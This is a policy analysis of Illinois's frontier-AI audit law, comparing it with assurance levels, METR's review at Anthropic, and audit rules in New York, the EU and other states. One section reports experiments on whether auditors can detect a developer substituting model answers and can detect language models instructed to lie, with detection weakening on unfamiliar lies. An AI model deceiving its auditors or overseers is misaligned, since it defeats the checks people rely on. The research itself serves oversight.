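An audit can range from a two-week document review to continuous monitoring of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* divides this range into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the auditor's conclusions. Its 2026 cost estimates are rough, and its dates for the higher levels depended on heavy investment beginning soon.

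| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Model's responses, some internal documents, statements by staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
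| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and can discover that a company was careless or reported only its favorable results. Auditors at these two levels cannot reliably detect deliberate fraud. At the third level, they could detect most concealment. The fourth is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat, with certainty suited to an international treaty.

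The fictional Lakeshore AI finished its cyberattack tests four days after releasing a model. An auditor at the first level might ask the head of safety whether the tests were finished on time and accept a written assurance that they were. An auditor at the second level would read the test logs and find that the tests were finished late.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. It grants a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", which could support second-level work on a company's records, but it doesn't guarantee interviews or access to a model's internals. A developer and an auditor who both wanted a quick audit could probably agree on something close to the first level. Cost would be a poor reason to do so, since a $1 million audit would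 equal about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate.

A different obstacle keeps audits under the Act from reaching the third level, which requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Illinois has developers hire and pay their own auditors. The second level also calls for independence rules that Illinois lacks, such as waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

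The proposal's 48 listed authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from a larger audit market. The authors are also among the people who know most about what an audit can detect. They concede that first-level work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They also warn that parts of a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, which is a serious problem for an annual report.

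### What extra access buys

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access helps an auditor, and whether more data or computing power could make up for not having it. They built small neural networks to simulate auditors and gave them different amounts of each resource on three tasks.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for the task. Access to the models' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditing network reduced it by up to 0.10. The models' outputs already contained the answer, so the auditor mostly needed more outputs and the capacity to analyze them.

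Another task tested whether an auditor could detect cheating by a developer. The auditor sent a question to a model, and the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing two of its three internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05.

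In the last task, the auditor had to tell whether four publicly available language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lying. With 3,000 conversations and no access to internal layers, it scored 0.90. With only 100 conversations and one internal layer, it scored slightly higher, at 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer it reached 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing. However, the auditor had learned from models that had been told to lie. On new kinds of lies, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

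These results weaken the claim that an auditor always needs complete access. They also show that limited access fails when the company may be supplying false evidence. This is a risk in Illinois, where the developer hands over the materials and may have reason to hide a broken promise. The experiments differ from a real audit, though. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and an Illinois auditor will spend more time on release records than on a model's internal layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify access, data and computing together for each purpose. The Illinois Act mentions only access and leaves the details to the contract.

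### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a trial of the access that Illinois will require. Staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

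METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by describing its redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, although METR could share its main conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. The public can read that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but cannot check most of the best evidence for it.

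METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The Illinois Act gives auditors no such right. The developer describes what it has removed and why, but nobody has to tell readers how much the conclusions depend on the missing material. An Illinois auditor could ask for METR's terms in its contract, but the developer could refuse and hire someone else.

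The wording of the Illinois Act allows fewer redactions than METR accepted, because each one needs a reason that the Act recognizes, such as protecting trade secrets. The difference might be small in practice, because information that would help a competitor build better models comes close to meeting the definition of a trade secret. Anthropic could probably have justified many of the same redactions under the Act.

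The visit also showed that an outsider can find differences between a private document and its public version. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

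An Illinois auditor could make the same comparison, because the Act guarantees auditors access to unredacted versions of whatever a developer publishes under it. The auditor would then have to decide whether the public sentence was materially misleading, which Section 10 prohibits. The sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubts. Reasonable auditors could disagree about whether that was misleading, and the decision would fall to the one working for Anthropic.

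METR has also published unfavorable findings about a company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The Illinois mandate does not require auditors to make this kind of criticism.

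### Audits already required in New York City and Europe

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software favors people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. The law did not clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors worked out the answers themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting data. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers had not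 necessarily broken the law. Each employer decides whether its software is covered, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Illinois should avoid most of that last problem. The Act covers only a handful of well-known companies, so a missing report will stand out, and it also gives auditors a right to materials. But it refers to "best practices" without naming them, so the companies and their auditors will have to decide what counts as an adequate audit, much as they did in New York. They will have more to decide in Illinois, because the auditor has to interpret promises that the company wrote rather than calculate ratios by a method that the city prescribed, as in New York.

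The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer match, because its audits apply to very large companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Holistic AI, a smaller AI specialist, audited Wikipedia. These audits suggest that accounting firms will take on an unfamiliar technical subject when the law requires companies to pay for the work.

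The EU also set stricter conditions. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. A company that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. Companies may remove confidential information from the published report but must send the complete report to regulators. Illinois has none of these rules, although the May 11 text came close to the one on confidential information.

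Illinois cannot reuse the content of the European audits, which test compliance with duties in EU law, such as giving users a way to appeal when a platform removes their posts. The European Commission also issued detailed rules on audit methods before the first reports were due. An accounting firm that moves from auditing TikTok to auditing OpenAI will know how to collect evidence and document a finding, but it will have no comparable rules for deciding whether OpenAI has kept a promise to hold catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

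## What audit rules have other states passed or proposed?

California and New York, whose laws Illinois followed closely, considered requiring audits of AI developers but dropped the idea. The Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois in July 2026, voting to require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of each large developer's models every four months, but the House has not agreed. Several other measures deal with the assessors, including independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that some states would license or designate to assess AI companies.

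| State | Measure | Role of outside assessors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | None required, but developers must disclose how far they used any | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Same as California | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Illinois Act | Yearly compliance audit | Law, audits begin in 2028 |
| Massachusetts | Chapter 93M, in the Senate's economic development bill | Yearly compliance audit, plus independent evaluation at least every 120 days | House and Senate still negotiating, lapses after January 5, 2027 |
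| California | Assure Act | Auditors placed inside major AI companies | Newly introduced |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Yearly third-party audit | Probably dead |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | State criteria for IVOs and a registry of auditors | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| Ohio | HB 628 | Voluntary licensing of IVOs | Unclear, lapses on December 31 unless passed |
| Virginia | SB 384 | Study of whether an IVO system is feasible | Unclear |

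### How California dropped its audit

Most of the text Illinois later adopted came from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the law sets no specific standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

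An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement in 2025 to satisfy opponents, although the state's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits. Winshell (2025) says in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened more broadly after lobbying by the technology industry.

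California's legislature had already passed a yearly compliance audit requirement in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom said he objected to strict standards based on a model's size, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, and he did not single out the audit.

### When New York dropped its audit

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance and send yearly reports to the state's attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Senators introduced their version on March 27, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025).

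New York lawmakers had removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act by June 12, 2025, when both chambers passed the bill. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) sets out the duties in the version they passed, which include a written safety protocol, safeguards and access for state officials to the unredacted protocol, but no audit. That version was numbered S 6953-B. New York adds a letter each time lawmakers amend a bill, so they removed the audit clause in one of two revisions.

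New York Governor Kathy Hochul did not remove the audit from the RAISE Act, but she weakened the bill in other ways. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on December 19. The legislature then made the agreed changes in a second bill, S 8828, which limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and set a start date of January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

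New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires developers to publish the same framework and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, which could give the state more capacity to check what companies publish. Some secondary sources still list an audit among the law's requirements. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, for example, includes third-party audits in its summary of the bill that passed in June 2025, probably because it relied on an earlier version.

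### What Massachusetts would require

The Massachusetts proposal is part of a $575 million economic development bill that also deals with housing, e-bikes and happy hours. The text that the Massachusetts Senate (2026) received from its budget committee on July 16 would add a chapter on frontier AI, chapter 93M, to state law. The chapter would cover nearly the same companies as the Illinois Act, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. The attorney general would enforce it, with the same maximum penalties as in Illinois.

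The committee's text did not require an audit, and some of its requirements were weaker than Illinois's. Developers would have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. But the text would require companies to explain how they assess their models' ability to automate AI research, which is not on California's list of framework topics.

The Massachusetts Senate (2026) then adopted amendment 471, offered by Senator Michael Rush, which added three duties:

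- a public risk report, updated at least every 180 days;
- a yearly compliance audit;
- an independent evaluation of the developer's models at least every 120 days.

The audit clause copies the Illinois one almost word for word, including the list of what the auditor's report must contain. The risk report is more demanding. It must state how much of each type of catastrophic risk remains after the company's safeguards, and give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It must also cover models that only the company's staff use, if they are materially more capable than anything the company has released.

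The evaluators would then check that report. They would have to judge whether the company's methods are rigorous, whether its redactions are appropriate and whether they disagree with its overall conclusion. They would also make their own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk and of the models' ability to automate AI research. The developer would have to give them access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The Illinois Act does not guarantee auditors such access or answers.

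The Illinois auditor would report that the fictional developer Lakeshore AI finished its cyberattack tests late, four days after releasing a model. If Lakeshore had finished them on time, the auditor would have nothing to report, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. A Massachusetts evaluator, by contrast, could run harder tests on the model and publish its conclusion that Lakeshore had underestimated the risk.

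The two schedules require at least three evaluations a year. If Lakeshore published risk reports on January 1 and June 30, it would have to hire an evaluator within 30 days of each. Evaluations in January and July would be about 180 days apart, which exceeds the 120-day limit, so Lakeshore would need another in the spring.

The amendment also addresses several weaknesses of the Illinois audit. Assessors would have to be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. Before accepting a job, they would have to certify this to the attorney general and disclose their funding and any other recent work for the company. Assessors, not the developer, would publish the public version of their report. The attorney general would write qualification standards and explore a licensing system, and could rate assessors on the quality of their work. The state could also arrange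 pooled funding, so that the developer would no longer be the assessor's only source of pay. Until it did, the developer would pay, as in Illinois.

### Problems in the Massachusetts text

Under the Massachusetts proposal, audit and evaluation duties could apply from January 1, 2027, a year before the first Illinois audit. But the attorney general would have a year to prepare the plan for evaluators, so the first evaluations could take place before any state standards existed. Illinois postponed its audits but did not use the extra time to write standards.

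Evaluating developers every four months would also take more people. If each of five developers had three evaluations a year as large as METR's review at Anthropic, the work would occupy about eight people full-time. The real number would be much higher, because METR studied one subject and each of these evaluations must cover every type of catastrophic risk. The amendment lets a developer divide the work among several evaluators, but if each evaluation took as long as METR's, there would be only short gaps between them.

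A harder objection is that evaluators may not be able to measure what the law requires them to judge. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement about the key risks. An evaluator could therefore reassure the public about a dangerous model. However, developers already rely on the same uncertain tests when they decide to release a model, and the amendment would require someone outside the company to explain publicly how far those tests can be trusted.

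The penalty clause in Chapter 93M also has a gap. It covers failing to publish a required document, breaking the company's own framework, making false statements and failing to report incidents. The Illinois Act penalizes a developer that fails to have its audit performed, but neither the committee's text nor amendment 471 adds a penalty to Chapter 93M for failing to hire an auditor or evaluator. A company that hired nobody could argue that it had no report to publish. The attorney general would have power to issue regulations and might close the gap that way, but it would be safer for lawmakers to fix the clause.

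Even a very unfavorable evaluation would not stop a model's release, because the state could not use the findings to halt AI development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The findings' effect would depend on how customers, investors and the press responded, and on whether the attorney general found a false statement in the company's own risk report.

### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

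The Massachusetts Senate passed its bill on July 24, 2026. The House had passed its own version, which had no rules on frontier AI, by 148 to 2 on July 8. The House rejected the Senate's text, and on July 30 each chamber appointed three members to a conference committee to negotiate a compromise (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One of the senators is Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

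The committee had not produced a compromise by early December. Any compromise must pass both chambers by January 5, 2027, when the session ends, and Governor Maura Healey must approve it. Bills that miss the deadline expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce them in the new legislature.

It is uncertain whether the AI provisions will pass. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said in November that he did not expect lawmakers to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. On December 3 the House's chief budget negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, also said some might fail, but his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Even if the economic development bill passes, it might not include the AI provisions, because the House could insist on removing them as a condition of a deal. Healey did not include them in her original proposal and has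 been trying to attract AI companies to the state.

### California and Michigan

California may go further than Massachusetts. In early December 2026, lawmakers there introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside major AI companies. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. In an emergency, state officials could stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Neither the Illinois Act nor the Massachusetts proposal gives a state that power.

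The California bill is at the very start of the legislative process, and the state has twice dropped an audit requirement before it became law. But the bill matters more than a similar one in another state would, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in June 2025, would require large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. It has probably run out of time, because the House's chance to advance its own bills effectively ended in the first week of December (Begay and Jackson, 2026, *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window*). Only bills the House had already passed could still get through the Senate before the session ends.

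### Licensing and registering the auditors

Some states have begun by setting rules for who can audit AI, leaving companies or later laws to decide whether audits take place. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two such bills. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars anyone unregistered from performing a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define that term as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

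These laws regulate audits but do not require any frontier developer to have one. CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that they do, while StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is more accurate. The laws would become much more important if the Assure Act passed, because California would then both require developers to be audited and list who may audit them. An audit under the Illinois Act probably would not count as a covered audit, since "state law" most naturally means California's own. Illinois companies and officials could still use California's criteria to judge which auditors are competent.

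The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. Auditors do face that risk, since they might have to register separately in several states. But avoiding it would mean waiting for unfinished standards, and Illinois will need auditors in 2028 even if those standards aren't ready.

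The nonprofit Fathom has promoted voluntary AI audits in several states. Under its plan, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a company could choose to have an approved panel test its models, and would receive some legal immunity if it showed that it met safety standards. Ohio's House Bill 628 follows this voluntary approach and has the state license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Virginia's Senate Bill 384 calls for a study of whether an IVO system is feasible.

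The companies with the most to hide can decline a voluntary assessment. The promise of immunity is meant to persuade them to take part, but if an IVO wrongly approved a dangerous model, people harmed by the model might find it harder to win compensation. The Illinois audit carries no such immunity, so a careless auditor there would not weaken anyone's right to sue.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

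OpenAI wants state laws to match. In April 2026 it urged Illinois to align its rules with those of California and New York, and when Massachusetts proposed stronger rules, it recommended the Illinois model instead. In August its policy executives wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google also opposes the Massachusetts provisions.

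Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. His comparison fairly describes the extra work, but it does not show that the work is unnecessary. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* instead compares evaluation by an IVO to a crash test, which examines the product, while an audit would examine the company's paperwork.

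OpenAI also told Ryan that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. The text of Amendment 471 gives little support for this claim, because it ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports and does not require a company to finish an evaluation before releasing a model. Evaluations would take up safety staff's time, which could slow a release indirectly, and a company might choose to wait for a favorable report.

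The Massachusetts audit clause is nearly identical to the Illinois one, so the same auditor could probably prepare one report for both states. The additional duties in Massachusetts do not contradict anything in Illinois, and a company could obey both laws by meeting the stricter requirement each time. This compatibility also weakens the argument about fragmentation. Fragmentation would become a serious problem if states imposed incompatible requirements, such as different tests for the same danger.

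Anthropic has supported successively stronger state laws. It backed SB 53, endorsed the Illinois Act, citing the audit, and then called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." It says states should act while there is no federal standard. It also paid for MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a survey of 1,264 registered voters in which 75 percent supported the state's AI package and 13 percent opposed it. Interviews ended on July 1, three weeks before the Senate adopted amendment 471, so the result is not evidence that voters support evaluations every four months.

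Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what regulation should do and how best to get it. According to Fathom's comparison of their national proposals, Anthropic would let government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, while OpenAI would give government an advisory role. OpenAI nevertheless supported both of California's auditor laws and, on the day Newsom signed them, called for mandatory national safety requirements.

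### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that the companies a law is supposed to control shape it to suit themselves. Critics have used the term for two different accusations. One is that large AI companies support regulation to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

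Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The Illinois and Massachusetts audit rules have the same exemption. A company that grows past the threshold would face new costs but could afford them by then.

Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large rivals. Its own policy already provides for regular risk reports and external reviewers, and Massachusetts would require OpenAI and Google to build much the same process. This advantage is a better reason for suspicion than the supposed harm to startups, but one would expect it from any law based on the most careful company's existing practice. Anthropic would also lose the freedom to abandon the reports or choose reviewers who failed the state's independence rules.

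Critics also accuse companies of endorsing mild laws to head off strong ones. Capitol News Illinois reported in May 2026 that Illinois lawmakers were pursuing a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". The companies had good reason to like the starting point, since California and New York had both removed their audit requirements. OpenAI's use of the Illinois Act to argue against the Massachusetts proposal fits the accusation well. OpenAI responds that inconsistent laws cause confusion without making anyone safer.

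In April 2026, OpenAI cited laws that required no audit as a model. By August, after Illinois had enacted an audit requirement, OpenAI was recommending a yearly audit to Massachusetts. This suggests that a stronger law in one state can change what OpenAI asks of the next. Companies that oppose evaluations every four months therefore have a reason to stop that requirement in Massachusetts before another legislature copies it.

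## Would leaving Illinois free a company from the audit?

Leaving would probably free a company from the audit, but only if it cut every connection between its frontier models and the state. The Illinois Act does not settle the question, and no court has interpreted it. Section 18 forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this ..." unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its fee. The audit duty in Section 10(d) does not contain that phrase and applies to any "large frontier developer", a term defined by computing power and revenue, not location.

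### Two readings of the audit duty

On the broad reading, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor, whether or not it does business in Illinois. The main argument for this reading is that legislators wrote a territorial limit into one section and left it out of another, and courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate. The Act's purpose also gives this reading some support, because catastrophic harm can cross state lines. Someone in Indiana could use a model that is unavailable in Illinois to make a pathogen that spreads to Chicago. But under the broad reading, Illinois would also require audits of companies in Paris or Beijing that have never had a customer in the state.

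On the narrow reading, the duty covers only developers with some connection to Illinois. Illinois courts presume that a state law has no effect outside the state unless its text clearly shows that legislators intended it to. The leading case is *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), in which policyholders from most of the country sued the insurer for repairing their cars with cheaper parts not made by the original manufacturers. State Farm has its headquarters in Bloomington, Illinois, but the Illinois Supreme Court held that people whose cars were damaged and repaired elsewhere could not sue under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, because the act covers a transaction only if its circumstances occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Section 10(d) contains no language about conduct outside Illinois, so the presumption applies to it.

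A strict version of the *Avery* test could free even companies that still operate in Illinois from the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and most of what an auditor would examine, such as safety frameworks and release decisions, happens outside Illinois. A court would probably resist that result, because the audit duty would then apply to almost no one. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court for California rejected a similar argument about Illinois's biometric privacy law. Facebook said it processed users' photos on servers in other states, but the court thought it reasonable to infer that legislators meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the relevant activity took place elsewhere.

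A court would most likely use the wording of Section 18 as the test for the audit too. Latham & Watkins reads the whole Act this way. The firm expects companies already covered in California or New York to be covered in Illinois as well if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. It does not explain why that condition would apply to Section 10(d).

Illinois could settle this question by adding one sentence to its law. New York's RAISE Act, as lawmakers passed it in June 2025, had a scope clause that limited the whole law to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Illinois legislators put nearly the same phrase in only one section. The state could argue that the legislators considered a general limit and rejected it. A company could answer that they took the limit for granted, and that Section 18 shows which developers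 they had in mind. New York has rewritten much of its law since June 2025, so the clause is more useful as an example of how to draft a limit than as evidence of how the two states' laws now differ.

The state might take an official view on this question before the first audit. A company that claimed to have left Illinois would presumably stop filing the disclosure statement, which is due from January 2027. If the state emergency agency disagreed, it would have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, and the company could argue there that it no longer had a model in Illinois. The agency would decide only whether Section 18 applied, but the same facts would matter for the audit.

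### What a company would have to switch off

If the narrow reading is right, whether leaving Illinois frees a company from the audit depends on what counts as a connection to the state. The Act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...". The definition excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation, so a company that left the Illinois market could still let a university laboratory in Chicago test its model without deploying it. The Act does not define "develop" or "operate".

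Geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in a given place, would deal with some connections but not others.

| Connection to Illinois | Would geoblocking end it? | What else the company would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Mostly | Close accounts with Illinois billing addresses |
| Access through cloud resellers | Only if the resellers block Illinois too | Change its contracts with resellers |
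| Models built into other firms' products | Often not | Forbid use in Illinois and check compliance |
| Staff in Illinois | No | Move staff who work on frontier models |
| Data centers in Illinois | No | Run frontier models elsewhere |
| Published model weights | No, for copies already downloaded | Stop offering the weights, though copies would remain |

The consumer app is the simplest case. A company can estimate users' locations from their devices' network addresses and block those in Illinois, but a virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Chicago appear to be in Toronto. The Act sets no standard for how well a block must work. A company that prohibited users from evading the block and closed the accounts it caught doing so could reasonably say that it did not make the model available in Illinois. That would be harder to believe if the company kept charging thousands of credit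 cards with Illinois addresses.

Business accounts are harder to block. Suppose a New York bank buys access to a model for all its staff, including 300 people in Chicago. If the bank routes their internet traffic through New Jersey, the developer's block won't stop them. The developer would have to ask the bank to exclude its Chicago office and rely on the bank to do it.

Many businesses get models from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which resell access to models that other companies developed. The Act does not settle whether a reseller making a model available to a customer in Illinois counts as deployment by the developer. Illinois's law against price gouging on generic drugs, which took effect in 2024, addresses resale by barring a manufacturer from defending itself on the ground that it "did not directly sell a product to a consumer residing in Illinois". The AI law has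 no equivalent, which helps a developer that sells only to resellers outside Illinois. If that developer argued successfully that the resale was not its own deployment, people in Illinois could go on using the model and nobody would owe an audit, since the Act does not cover companies that only resell access.

The same problem arises when another firm builds a model into its own software. A hospital in Peoria might use a note-taking program from a company in Texas. The program sends each recording from the company's Texas servers to a model in Oregon, so the developer sees a request from Texas. The developer's contract could forbid the software company to serve customers in Illinois, but the developer would have to rely on reports or its own audits to check compliance. A court could reasonably say that the developer deployed the model in Texas. It could also point out that the definition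 of "deploy" includes "combination with other software", so legislators had products like this one in mind.

A company that blocks customers in Illinois could still be subject to the audit because of its employees and equipment there. An engineer who helps to train a frontier model from an apartment in Evanston may be developing it "in part" in Illinois. A salesperson in the same apartment probably isn't, although their sales might be evidence that the company deploys the model there. A company that uses an Illinois data center to answer questions from users in Japan is arguably operating the model in the state, even if nobody in Illinois can use it. Google has offices in Chicago, and Meta has a large data center in DeKalb, Illinois. Neither company would have to close these sites to leave, but it would have to keep frontier models out of them. A developer that rents servers would also need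 to know whether they are in Illinois, where Microsoft operates one of its cloud regions.

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't stop people in Illinois who downloaded them from running the model, and other websites may continue to distribute copies. Whether the company is still deploying the model depends on whether deployment is a single act or a continuing state. The Act requires a developer to keep its audit reports "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", which suggests that deployment continues over time and can end. On that reading, a company would end its deployment when it stopped offering the weights, even if copies remained in use. The state could answer that the company gave permission to copy the model and never withdrew it. A license that excluded Illinois would help the company only with later downloads.

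A company that kept only its newest model out of Illinois would probably still face the audit. A safety framework must apply to all of a developer's frontier models, and the audit clause doesn't divide the work by model, so one older frontier model left on sale in the state could subject the whole company to the audit. On the narrow reading, a company could avoid the audit and keep some of its Illinois customers by withdrawing every frontier model and continuing to sell models below the Act's computing threshold.

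### Two Indiana laws that went too far

The federal Constitution may also limit what Illinois can require of a company that has left. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It is well established that a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, or impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Courts disagree about whether the rule also forbids a state to regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders, even if the state treats all businesses alike. This disputed limit is called the extraterritoriality principle.

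The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has twice relied on the third part to rule against Indiana. *Midwest Title Loans v. Mills* (2010) involved a company in Illinois that made loans secured by borrowers' cars. If such a lender advertised in Indiana, that state treated its loans to Indiana residents as Indiana transactions, even when the borrower signed the contract and collected the money in Illinois. The court held that Indiana could not regulate loans made entirely in another state. By the same reasoning, Illinois would have trouble treating a Chicago resident's use of an AI app during a trip to Indiana as a deployment in Illinois.

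The second case, *Legato Vapors, LLC v. Cook*, involved audits. In 2015 Indiana required a permit from every maker of e-cigarette liquid whose products were sold in the state. To get one, a manufacturer had to meet Indiana's standards for commercial kitchens, wherever its factory was, sign a five-year contract with an outside security firm and submit to random audits. The requirements for the security firm were so specific that only one company in the United States qualified, and it was in Indiana. Judge David Hamilton (2017) noted the obvious suspicion of favoritism but did not base the decision on it. The court ruled for the three out-of-state manufacturers because Indiana was directly regulating factories in other states.

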